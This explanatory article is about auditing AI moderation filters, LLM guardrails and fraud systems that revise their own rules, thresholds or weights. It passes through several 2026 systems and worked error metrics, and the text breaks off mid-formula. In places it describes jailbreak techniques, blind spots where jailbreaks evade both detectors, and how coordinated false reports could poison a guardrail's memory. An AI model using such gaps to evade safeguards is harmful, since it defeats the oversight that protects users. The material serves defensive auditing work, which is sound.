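# Auditing AI Enforcement Systems That Rewrite Their Own Rules

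## What it means for an enforcement system to change its own rules

An enforcement system is software that decides whether a case breaks a policy and then acts on that decision. Social networks use these systems as moderation filters for posts. Companies that sell AI products use them as guardrails, which screen users' prompts and the language model's answers. Banks and insurers use them to check card payments and insurance claims and to look for fraud.

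The policy is the operator's statement of what it allows and forbids. People usually write it in ordinary language, which leaves much open to interpretation, so the system decides each case using a more exact rule set. The rule set consists of the written rules the software follows, the past cases it compares new ones with, the weights of its classifiers (the numbers inside a trained model that turn a case into a score), and its thresholds (the scores above which the system acts). A revision is one change to the rule set, released as a new version. In a self-revising system, the software itself proposes the revisions.

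The rule set can change while the policy stays the same. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told users that it was changing how it enforced its Community Standards but not the standards themselves. If the new enforcement removes a post that the old enforcement would have left up, the user is still subject to a different rule in practice.

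### Four things a system can change

Rule changes are easiest to picture when the rules are written down. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model writes text-matching patterns from labelled examples, receives samples of the patterns' failures, and then adds, edits or deletes patterns. After this learning ends, the patterns run without the model. RuleChef was tested mainly on finding personal information in court decisions, which is not enforcement, but a moderation filter could revise its rules in the same way. The rules can also be prose. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a model turns a labelling error into a single IF/THEN principle, adds a condition for when the principle does not apply, and merges it into the guideline to make the next version. The model's instructions forbid changes that would reverse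 labels already known to be correct.

Other systems keep their rules as stored precedents. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system developed at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that judges a post by its resemblance to earlier ones. A frozen model reduces the post to a short structured description, a search finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000, and each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its own label. If the operator relabels a stored case, posts that resemble it can get a different verdict even though no model has changed. A memory can also hold general statements. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts from users' reports of wrong decisions by a guardrail. A language model condenses these reports into short policy statements, such as that sharing public information is appropriate even for professionals in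 confidential roles. The system consults the relevant statements when it judges a new request, while the underlying guardrail stays fixed.

A threshold revision changes what the system does at a given score, but not the scores themselves. Meta (2022) described this division between scoring and action in its own moderation. One model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to reviewers. Changing one number in the second system can change what happens to a great many posts. CaseLaw has a threshold for every stored case, so its library holds tens of thousands of them.

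Finally, retraining changes a classifier's weights, which is the hardest kind of revision to inspect. An auditor can compare two versions of a written rule line by line, list the relabelled precedents, or note that a threshold moved from 0.80 to 0.78. But a classifier can have millions or billions of weights, and an auditor can learn almost nothing from reading them about which posts will now be removed. It is more practical to run both versions on the same stored cases and compare the verdicts, a procedure known as replay.

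### The revision loop

Self-revising systems have very different components, but most go through the same cycle, and a person can be involved at any point in it.

1. The current version decides cases. A person may take the ones it cannot settle: CaseLaw refers a post to human review when no stored case is similar enough to vote.
2. Feedback arrives on some of those decisions, from appeals, user reports, reviewers or another model. A person may check whether the feedback is right.
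3. The system drafts a revision. A person may edit the draft or reject it.
4. The draft goes through a release gate, the test a revision must pass before it takes effect. A person may have to sign off on the result.
5. The new version replaces the old one, and its decisions give rise to the next round of feedback. A person may watch the results and restore the earlier version.

Operators fill these roles very differently. At Meta, people write policy, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision when someone appeals a disabled account, so its system is not fully self-revising. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Sangfor has run a nearly complete loop in production since April 2026, with people at only two points. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) removes people from the updating altogether. It defends against jailbreaks,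 which are prompts written to get a model past its restrictions. One detector checks the prompt and another checks the model's answer. When the first misses a jailbreak and the second catches it, the system stores the missed prompt as a candidate for the next update. But a jailbreak that gets past both detectors produces no such feedback, however often it succeeds.

Feedback from people can be wrong too, and early evidence is thin. Kim and colleagues therefore hold back a broad policy statement until enough reports support it. They start by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for the statement's accuracy, update on the reports for and against it, and use a low quantile of the resulting distribution as the confidence score. With the 5% quantile, for example, a statement with no reports against it scores 0.22 if one report supports it and 0.87 if twenty do.

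Because the loop is closed, a bad revision can affect later rounds. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that an updated guardrail also shapes the material for later updates. Better detection today therefore does not show whether the examples behind the update were sound or how they will affect later versions.

### Counting the errors

A release gate needs a measure of quality, and the usual measures are calculated from four counts. Suppose a social network receives 1,000,000 posts a day, and 1% of them (10,000) violate its policy. Its filter removes 9,000 of the violations (true positives) and misses 1,000 (false negatives). It also removes 6,000 posts that the policy permits (false positives) and leaves up the other 984,000 permitted posts (true negatives).

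Recall is the share of violations that the filter catches, here 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of its removals that are correct, here 9,000 of 15,000, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.72. Accuracy is of little use when violations are rare. This filter gets 99.3% of posts right, but a filter that removed nothing would get 99% right.

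Now consider two revisions. Revision A lowers the threshold slightly, and revision B raises it.

| | Before | Revision A | Revision B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 9,000 | 9,200 | 8,100 |
| Violations missed (false negatives) | 1,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Permitted posts removed (false positives) | 6,000 | 8,000 | 4,400 |
| Permitted posts left up | 984,000 | 982,000 | 985,600 |
| Recall | 90% | 92% | 81% |
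| Precision | 60% | 53.5% | 64.8% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Revision A changes the verdict on only about 0.2% of permitted posts, but this means removing 2,000 more of them every day to catch 200 more violations. Revision B removes 1,600 fewer permitted posts and nearly doubles the number of missed violations, while F1 stays the same. The gate used by Kovács and colleagues keeps a patch only if F1 on held-out examples does not fall or precision improves, and revision B meets both conditions. That rule is defensible for a tool that deliberately favours precision, but it could be a serious mistake for a filter meant to catch credible threats.

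People at Meta directed a revision of the second kind in early 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some that made too many mistakes and added layers of review. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its work on reducing mistakes. The published figures do not separate the two causes.

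The choice of denominator also affects such figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the same wrongful removals at about one in ten of everything removed and less than one in a thousand of everything posted. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. It also gives prevalence, but not recall.

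Recall is harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains, reviewers label a sample of the content the company has acted on. Estimating recall means searching through everything the filter left up. In the example above, the 1,000 missed violations are among 985,000 posts, so a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about one violation.

### Why a single audit expires

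An audit result describes the version that the auditor tested. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how quickly such a result can go out of date. Language models from five providers decided whether to invest, and how much, in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini ran the test three times over 13 months. A year after the September 2025 round, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. New York City, by comparison, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

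The providers made those changes, and their customers had no say in them. The operator of a self-revising system is better placed than those customers because it runs the loop and can record every version. But new versions may come within days of each other, and each is meant to change some verdicts. An audit can also become outdated when the rules stay the same but the world changes (concept drift).

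Facchini recommends re-auditing when the model changes rather than at fixed intervals, and recording the model version for every response. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes something similar for the most advanced models. A certificate would specify the model version and safety configuration it is based on, and after a material change it would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed the change. There is no agreement yet on what counts as material. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) seeks an alternative to constant re-auditing, and asks how much information an auditor needs to certify a fairness property when the owner may keep making updates that preserve that property.

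Whichever arrangement an operator adopts, an auditor examining a new version has to establish what changed, why it changed, what effect the change had, whom it affected, and whether the operator can undo it. Comparing the two versions shows what changed in written rules and thresholds, but reveals little about changes in weights. The reason for the revision should be in the feedback that triggered it, if the operator kept that feedback. The auditor can measure the effect by replaying the same posts through the new version and a frozen reference, which is an earlier version kept unchanged for this purpose. Totals do not show who is affected. Revision A's 2,000 additional wrongful removals are about one in 500 permitted posts across the whole network, but if they all fell on speakers of a dialect who write 20,000 permitted posts a day, they would be one in ten of those speakers' permitted posts.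 To undo a revision, the operator needs the old version in working order and a way to find and restore the posts that the new one removed.

### The operator's monitoring and the outside audit

Monitoring is the operator's ongoing measurement of a system in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines it broadly as any measurement made after a system is at least partly in operation. The report divides monitoring into six categories, from security to large-scale effects on people. The most relevant here is functionality, which concerns whether the system continues to work as intended. Tests before release cannot establish this alone, because they mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what real users do.

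Monitoring can catch short-lived errors quickly. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of false positives at Meta for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period, and a yearly inspection could easily have missed it. But the operator also controls how violations are measured. When the measured prevalence of several kinds of violating content rose in the third quarter of 2025, Meta attributed the rise largely to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which had altered how reviewers labelled the samples.

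An outside audit is slower, but the auditor has less stake in the result. The European Union requires one at least once a year for very large online platforms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), a platform should avoid appointing a firm that has tested its moderation system for internal purposes, and must give the auditor access to its algorithmic systems and testing environments. Each audit must cover a period that starts no later than the end of the period covered by the previous audit. This is useful for a self-revising system because every version in force during the year falls within the audit's scope, including those the operator has already replaced.

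The auditor's independence is limited because the platform selects the auditor, and the auditor's criteria start from the benchmarks the platform uses. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a company's internal audit department is not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own, and letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

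## How systems rewrite written rules and retrain classifiers

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023) describes a method for improving moderation rules with the language model GPT-4. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples by it. GPT-4 then reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for the ambiguity that caused the difference, and clarify the guideline. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI estimated that the method cut the time a policy change takes from months to hours. An operator with a lot of content can also use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

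People controlled every revision in this loop. The experts decided when to start, wrote the new wording and judged whether it was good enough, while GPT-4 helped them see where the wording was unclear. With the later model presented in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, revisions take effect at once because the model reads the policy each time it classifies something. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI can update policies in production faster with its internal version of this model than by retraining a classifier. But classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy text, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*.

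A model can also write the first draft of a policy. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a one-sentence definition of a forbidden category and let it search the web for rules, discard the weak ones and arrange the rest into a policy. They then replaced one section of an advertising policy with the model's version and measured how well a second model applied the result. For exploitative advertisements, the machine-written section did almost as well as the experts' section, with an F1 of 0.91 against 0.92. For financial claims, it scored only 0.60, compared with 0.83 for the experts' section and 0.50 with the section left out. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the company's own compliance wording, which is hard to find on the open web. An operator's own cases contain that kind of knowledge, and four systems published in 2026 revise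 their rules using individual cases and feedback on them.

### Retraining a guardrail on its own mistakes

Sangfor sells a guardrail, a small classifier with 1.7 billion weights that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless. The system around it, called SESG, retrains the classifier when it misses a new jailbreak technique, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, or a harmful topic that the training data never covered. Sangfor's security staff collect new techniques from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and online forums. They learn about missing topics mostly from customers. A bank, for instance, might notice that the guardrail is letting through requests for help with gambling.

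SESG also searches for missing topics automatically. It measures how far each conversation is in meaning from its ten nearest training examples. It keeps the conversations whose distance is above a threshold, set at the level that only 1% of the training examples exceed when SESG compares each of them with the rest. It then groups similar conversations, and once a group has at least 30 members, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

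SESG recomputes this threshold with every new version because the training data has changed, and a topic the guardrail has learned should no longer count as new. This makes sense for finding threats, but an auditor cannot compare the number of alerts across versions. If alerts fall by half, customers may be sending less unfamiliar traffic, or the same traffic may be closer to the enlarged training set. To tell these apart, the auditor would have to score both periods against the same training set and threshold.

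The choice of trigger also limits what a system can learn. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that updates itself when a detector flags a prompt as unlike its training data. Against new jailbreaks, it reached its best defence rate after a median of two update steps. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on six new threats from Sangfor's traffic, the detector never flagged two: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, and dangerous safety advice, such as turning on an exhaust fan during a gas leak. These sentences look ordinary, so the guardrail never adapted to them, and its F1 stayed at 19 and 70 out of 100. The final version of Sangfor's own system scored 99 on both. Ming and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, but the result is what one would expect from a detector that looks for unusual form.

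After staff confirm a threat, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Several language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For gambling, the harmless examples are all near misses, such as a question about how banks detect illegal money flows. Without near misses, the guardrail could learn to block every mention of gambling. Another model checks each label against the boundary set in the staff's description.

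SESG next runs the deployed guardrail on each example eight times to find the hard ones. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence is 80% or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples and only some of the easy ones. Hard examples tend to have the label that the guardrail handles poorly, so SESG takes more of the easy examples from the other label. On gambling, the original guardrail caught only 43% of harmful requests. On role-play jailbreaks, it had the opposite problem and blocked 67% of harmless ones.

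Ming and colleagues tested this selection on both threats. Training on the hard examples alone lowered F1 by eight to nine points. Training on all 4,000 examples worked about as well as SESG's selection, with 97.3 against 98.6 on gambling and 98.5 against 98.4 on role-play. The main benefit is therefore a smaller training set, which matters because SESG reuses the data in every later round. But if a training label is wrong and the guardrail is right, SESG treats the disagreement as the guardrail's mistake, counts the example as hard, and always keeps it. The method therefore depends heavily on the earlier check of the labels.

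SESG trains each new version from a fresh copy of the base model, using all the data kept from the current and earlier rounds, instead of adjusting the weights of the version in service. Sangfor can therefore undo a bad round completely by returning to the previous version. However, every weight may differ between two versions, even if the revision was only about gambling, so an auditor needs replay to find out what else has changed.

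The release gate then sends the new version down one of three routes:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG writes new training examples and tries again. After a second failure, staff take over.
- If F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points, SESG deploys the version.
- In all other cases, SESG applies a corrective round of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed threats more than false alarms, and tests the version again.

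The 5-point limit applies to the loss since the last version, so permitted losses could build up over several releases. So far they have stayed small. F1 on classical-Chinese jailbreaks fell from 96.7 to 95.2 over three releases and was back at 96.2 two releases later. The rule also sets no separate limit on false positives and leaves out the six public safety benchmarks that Ming and colleagues used to track general performance. Five of the six scores were higher at the end than at the start. The sixth fell four points in one release and mostly recovered in the next, but the rule would not have stopped deployment even if the fall had been much larger. Some of the test sets are also small, such as the one for dangerous safety advice, which has 128 harmful cases and 56 harmless ones.

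Between April and June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and SESG closed 14 of them, meaning that the new version passed the gate. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples. The number of closed threats does not measure what share of such attacks still got through in live traffic afterwards. A round took about 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective stage, and needed about two hours of staff time. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand.

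Ming and colleagues count two points of human control: confirming a threat and taking over after a second failure. They keep the confirmation step because it makes the loop harder to poison with false examples. When discussing the deployment, they also mention a release review that new threats have to clear, but they don't explain who carries it out or what the reviewers look at. If a person can stop a version at that stage, the review is a third point of human control. An auditor would want to know about it because it comes after training and before the new version affects any customers.

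### Writing rules from users' reports

Sangfor needs eight powerful graphics processors and most of a day for each revision. LiSA, the system from Google and Seoul National University, avoids retraining by revising a memory of written statements. At the end of each day when users reported mistakes, a language model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad statements, each recommending allowing or refusing a kind of request. The software then merges statements with similar meanings.

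Broad statements tend to fail near the boundary between allowed and refused cases. For example, sharing information with a coworker may be fine for routine coordination but wrong if it includes a client's insurance details. LiSA therefore also looks for groups of similar reports in which some cases should be allowed and others refused. For each group, it writes narrower local rules that describe how the allowed cases differ from the refused ones. LiSA then shows the guardrail model the most relevant broad statements and local rules. If it finds none it can use, the guardrail decides as it would without memory.

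A broad statement needs enough evidence before LiSA will use it. The confidence score that Kim and colleagues use, described above, follows from a short formula when all the reports agree. If *s* reports support a statement and none contradict it, the probability that its accuracy is below *x* is *x* to the power *s* + 1. For the 5% quantile, their default, setting this equal to 0.05 gives

confidence = 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)).

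This gives a score of 0.22 for one confirmation and 0.87 for twenty, whereas a simple success rate would be 100% in both cases. A statement with no contradictions first passes the default threshold of 0.55 after five confirmations, when it scores 0.61. If one report contradicts it, it needs seven confirmations.

The threshold is a sensible way to hold back statements with little support, but LiSA counts evidence so generously that they can still pass. A new statement gets credit for every report in that day's batch whose corrected label matches its recommendation, whatever the report was about. Suppose ten reports arrive, nine of which call for refusal, and the model writes a statement based on two of the nine. The statement starts with nine reports in favour and one against, so its confidence is 0.64, which is high enough for LiSA to use it straight away.

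LiSA applies no threshold to local rules. Kim and colleagues argue that a threshold would suppress the exceptions these rules are meant to point out, so LiSA gives the guardrail model the counts to weigh instead. But two similar reports with opposite labels are enough to create a local rule, so one user's mistaken label can produce guidance that reaches the guardrail. LiSA also has no release gate for the memory as a whole, and it does not replay stored cases to check whether the new set of statements has made other decisions worse.

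Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in a simulation, with 50 or 60 benchmark cases a day for five to ten days. They randomly reversed some labels in the reports to imitate mistaken users. The table gives the final F1 on separate cases, averaged over three benchmarks. One comparison is the guardrail from *AGrail* (2025), which revises its checklist of safety checks during use.

| Method | Correct reports | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
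|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with no memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Revised checklist (*AGrail*) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad statements only, no threshold | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad statements help a great deal when reports are accurate, but they can also let one wrong report affect many later decisions. The confidence threshold limits this damage. With 20% of labels reversed, LiSA's score fell from 0.917 to 0.854 when Kim and colleagues removed the threshold, and to 0.883 when they replaced the quantile with the simple success rate. With accurate reports, removing the threshold barely changed the average score.

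The simulation was easier than real use in two ways. The guardrail received a report on every mistake it made, whereas real users are more likely to complain about a wrongly blocked request than about a leak they never noticed. The wrong labels were also independent of one another, whereas in real use five people could meet the default threshold by coordinating their reports. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong, and they recommend setting the threshold separately for each application.

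### Patching a long set of explicit rules

Reports about a guardrail may be sparse, but some operators already have staff who check every case. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the Chinese logistics company SF Express. The system audits disputes over liability for damaged parcels and approves or rejects each appeal. The researchers recorded two expert auditors at work, and a language model turned the recordings into a first set of written rules.

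The team then improved the rules in rounds. In each round they ran the rules on cases with known answers and sorted the errors into three types: no rule covered the case, a rule matched the case but gave the wrong answer, or two rules conflicted. They grouped errors with the same cause, wrote one patch for each cause, and kept a patch only if it did not break cases that the rules had previously got right. Fixing causes instead of individual errors takes fewer patches, so there are fewer chances to break something else.

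One early patch shows why such a check is needed. In the third round, the team added a rule to reject an appeal when the case carried a code for shared liability. But the company's software displays the current code, not the original, so a reviewer may have assigned it while handling the same appeal. Accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in the fifth round and returned to 90% after another patch made the model rely on the reviewer's description of their actions. Each round used only 10 to 20 cases, so these swings come from a few decisions. The rule was still wrong, though, and no document had explained how the code worked.

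The process has a human version and an automated one. In production, a human curator wrote the layers of rules over 22 days of daily error analysis, producing 1,193 lines of Python code that made its recommendations without calling a language model. The researchers tested the automated version separately, so the production figures are evidence about a person following a structured procedure and provide little evidence about a system that rewrites its own rules. Human auditors still decided every case, but they could see the code's recommendation, which may have influenced the answers that the researchers later treated as correct.

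Zha and colleagues put the size of the deployment at 3,349 cases. This is the total of the three labelled sets they used to measure accuracy, two of which they had drawn before the 22 days began.

| Labelled set | Cases | Accuracy if every appeal is approved | Accuracy of the production rules | Share of correct rejections found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the rules | 993 | 74.6% | 79.6% | 39% |
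| Drawn just before the 22 days | 1,462 | 76.6% | 77.3% | 29% |
| Drawn in the third week | 894 | 74.6% | 76.8% | 34% |

The middle row is the fairest test because the curator developed the rules on the first set and looked at patterns in the last set when writing the final changes. In that row, the rules were 0.7 percentage points more accurate than a policy of approving everything, well within the margin of error, and they found fewer than a third of the appeals that auditors rejected. As in the moderation example above, accuracy is a poor guide because one verdict is much more common than the other.

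Zha and colleagues also found that the documentation was wrong about how the code handled cases the rules could not settle. The code approved them all by default, and this default decided most of the cases. The documentation said that a language model handled them and that they made up less than 1% of the total, but the model never ran because the default came first. The researchers confirmed this by checking the reason recorded for every decision against the fixed wordings in the code. When they removed the default and let the model decide, accuracy fell on all three sets, and wrongful rejections in the middle set rose from 59 to 140. Although the default was more accurate, an auditor who relied on the documentation would have misunderstood how the system decided most appeals. The default also conflicts with a comment elsewhere in the code, which recommends erring towards rejection because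 staff can look at a rejected case again but cannot reverse an approval.

Recorded accuracy seemed to fall from 81.1% to 77.3% over the 22 days, mostly because the team had switched from one labelled set, the development set, to another, the middle set. On the development set alone, accuracy fell from its peak of 81.1% to 79.6%, while on the middle set it rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.3%. Replay on one fixed set avoids this confusion.

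### What happened without the gate

A practitioner at the company once redesigned the rules without going through this process, replacing 62 rules with a decision tree of four. Across five language models, the decision tree averaged 66.8% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for the refined rules and 70.3% for the same models with no rules. The team had refined the 62 rules on these same cases, so the comparison somewhat favors them, but the tree was also less accurate on 40 new cases, at 67.5% versus 75.1%. With one of the models, it correctly rejected only 2 of 31 appeals.

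Zha and colleagues conclude that every change needs a regression gate, a test that blocks a revision if it makes earlier results worse. Such a test would surely have caught this redesign. They also attribute the success of their automated version to its mechanical enforcement of the gate, but their results do not support this because the gate was switched off in the version that produced them.

In the automated version, one language model applies the rules while another diagnoses the errors and writes patches. After each round, the software reruns the 15 cases from the previous round and undoes the patches if accuracy has dropped by more than 2%. One case in 15 is nearly 7%, so a single additional error undoes the patches. This check is much less sensitive to damage outside those 15 cases. If a patch breaks one case in twenty, the chance that a random batch of 15 contains none of the broken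 cases is 0.95^15, or 46%.

The researchers ran the automated process with and without this gate. The gate made almost no difference to whether the rules approved or rejected correctly, but it lowered accuracy in assigning cases to categories by about five points, so they turned it off in what they call the deployed configuration. In an appendix, however, they write that the gate is always on during refinement and that they disabled only a separate gate at the time of use. These accounts conflict, because the gate they describe in detail works only during refinement. The account with measurements for both settings has the gate off. The word "deployed" is also misleading, because the code that ran in production was the curator's. The check there was manual, and the curator was supposed to test each edit on a fixed set of cases and accept a loss of no more than two percentage points.

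A simpler safeguard stayed on throughout. Before applying a patch, the software checks that the passage to be changed appears exactly once in the rules. In one run, this check rejected 11 of 35 first attempts. It prevents the software from changing the wrong passage, but it cannot detect a bad rule.

An eight-round run of the automated version costs $5 to $10, while the human version takes about 70 hours of expert time. On 139 held-out cases, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 80.6% accuracy with the automated rules and 77.2% with the human-refined rules, but 82.7% with no rules. The automated rules did help it find more of the appeals that deserved rejection, 79% instead of 56%, but it also wrongly rejected more appeals. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the company.

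### When the written rule is itself wrong

All of this assumes that an error calls for a better rule. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an AI agent that fails to follow a correct rule and one that follows a wrong rule. In one of its examples, an airline's written policy lets a customer service agent offer $50 to certain passengers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their booking. The airline meant to compensate them whether or not they wanted a change. An agent that refuses a passenger who only complains is following the written policy, so reminding it to follow the policy more carefully would not help.

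The distinction matters because rewriting a correct rule that the agent overlooked could spoil it. None of the three error types in Trace2Policy covers this case. This gap does little harm when rules run as code, which executes them the same way every time, but the automated version uses a language model to apply them. Zha and colleagues also trace about 40% of the mistakes remaining after refinement to cases where the correct answer was itself ambiguous, so some supposed errors are not errors.

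PolicyBank keeps a memory entry for each thing the agent can do, such as cancelling an insured booking. The entry lists when it applies, what to check first, who is eligible and what action to take. It also notes where it differs from the written policy. After every test task, a second language model reads the conversation and a person's feedback, then decides whether to add an entry, revise one or change nothing. Choi and colleagues describe no check that a revised entry must pass before it takes effect, so the agent can use it on the next task.

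PolicyBank depends on a trusted developer or tester who tries out the agent before deployment and comments on its behaviour. Choi and colleagues measured how much these comments matter, using 21 airline tasks built around gaps in the written policy. Without any memory, the agent passed 1% of the tasks. It passed 31% when the tester only marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, 74% when the tester also explained what the agent should have done, and 90% when a person wrote the correct rule directly. When the agent had to succeed on all four repeated attempts, the gaps widened, with 0% for pass or fail alone, 48% with explanations and 87% with the human-written rule.

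An explanation such as "offer compensation even if the passenger does not want to change the flight" already contains most of the new rule. PolicyBank mainly finds the entry that needs changing and turns the explanation into precise conditions. This is useful in a long policy, but it is less of an achievement than discovering the gap unaided. The test conditions were also favourable, because each group of tasks came directly after the task from which the agent had learned the rule.

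Even with trusted feedback, a revision can go too far. The written policy allowed passengers with travel insurance to cancel for health or weather reasons. After the tester explained that the agent should have accepted another reason, PolicyBank broadened the rule. The agent then passed the related tasks but also allowed an ineligible voluntary cancellation. Feedback on that mistake led to a third version, which distinguished unforeseen circumstances from voluntary changes of plan. This is a normal way to learn in testing, but in a live system every ineligible passenger who cancelled between the second and third versions would have received a refund. Replaying stored cases could have caught the problem earlier if they included a voluntary cancellation.

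Even the third version may not be right, because Choi and colleagues state the airline's true requirement in two ways. In one place the insurance covers legitimate unforeseen circumstances, and in another it covers any reason the passenger gives. The two statements lead to different decisions for a passenger who has merely changed their mind. More feedback cannot settle which is correct if the people giving it disagree about what the policy is for.

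LiSA is designed to handle incorrect reports and requires several to agree, while PolicyBank treats the person giving feedback as reliable and can rewrite a rule after a single comment. Choi and colleagues leave mistaken and malicious feedback to future work, so their results do not support letting ordinary users trigger such revisions after release. When PolicyBank works as intended, the agent's rules depart from the written policy, and an auditor who checks decisions against that policy will count the corrected decisions as violations. The note in each entry shows where the rules and the policy differ, but someone with authority over the policy still has to decide which should change.

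## How thresholds move, and how fraud teams check them

When a system rewrites a rule, an auditor can compare the new wording with the old. A threshold is a single number, which software can recalculate every day, or after every case, without anyone drafting or approving the change. The software needs a goal for this calculation, which may be the lowest total cost of errors, a fixed number of alerts or a fixed error rate. The choice of goal determines which cases get through when circumstances change.

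### Minimising the cost of errors

Suppose a bank's model gives each payment a probability *p* of being fraudulent. Blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank *F*, and letting a fraudulent one through costs *M*. If the bank blocks a payment, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because blocking is a mistake only when the payment is legitimate. If it allows the payment, its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Blocking is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

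*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

With *F* at $10 and *M* at $190, the threshold is 10 ÷ 200, or 0.05. If thieves switch to smaller purchases and the average loss falls to $90, the threshold doubles to 0.10. The bank now allows a payment with a 7% chance of fraud, which it would have blocked last month. That is correct if both costs are accurate, but someone had to estimate the cost of annoying a customer. An operator estimating the cost of wrongly removing a post doesn't even have a loss figure to start from.

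The formula also assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. If they stop being accurate, the risk the bank accepts can change even if the threshold doesn't. Suppose fraud doubles relative to legitimate payments and the bank does not retrain its model. The odds that a payment scoring 0.05 is fraudulent rise from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 9.5%. To keep blocking payments at a real risk of 5%, the bank would have to lower its threshold from 0.05 to about 0.026.

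### Filling a fixed number of alerts

Many systems send suspicious cases to analysts instead of blocking them, and analysts can check only a limited number a day. The simplest solution is to rank the cases by score and send the highest ones until the day's quota is full. The threshold is then the score of the last case sent.

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its analysts can review 500 alerts a day, and they recognise every fraud they see. Then fraud doubles to 400 payments a day, with the same spread of scores as before, and the bank hires no more analysts.

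| | Before | After, with 500 alerts | After, with the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Alerts | 500 | 500 | 650 |
| Fraud caught | 150 | 260 | 300 |
| Fraud missed | 50 | 140 | 100 |
| Recall | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| Precision | 30% | 52% | 46% |

The additional frauds fill the top of the ranking and push the threshold up to 0.85. Missed fraud has nearly tripled, but a manager looking at the analysts' work would see good news, since the number of alerts is steady, precision has risen from 30% to 52%, and the team catches 73% more fraud. Of the 90 additional misses, 50 come from the increase in fraud and would have happened at the old threshold too. The other 40 come from the higher threshold, and an auditor can find them only by replaying the day's payments at 0.80.

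When a threshold moves, the meaning of a policy can change while its wording stays the same. Analysts at the bank must still investigate suspicious payments, but a payment that scored 0.82 counted as suspicious last month and doesn't this month, and nobody at the bank decided that.

### Tracking a target error rate

A system can also adjust its threshold after each mistake to keep its error rate at a chosen level. The best-known method comes from conformal prediction, a family of techniques for giving a model's predictions a stated error rate. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced it for data that change over time.

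Suppose a bank holds suspicious payments until the customer confirms them, and it is willing to hold 5% of legitimate payments by mistake. (A real bank would choose a much lower rate, but 5% keeps the arithmetic short.) The system keeps a working rate, *a*(*t*), and sets the threshold at the score that this share of recent legitimate payments exceeded. After each legitimate payment, it updates the working rate:

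*a*(*t* + 1) = *a*(*t*) + *g* × (0.05 − err(*t*)).

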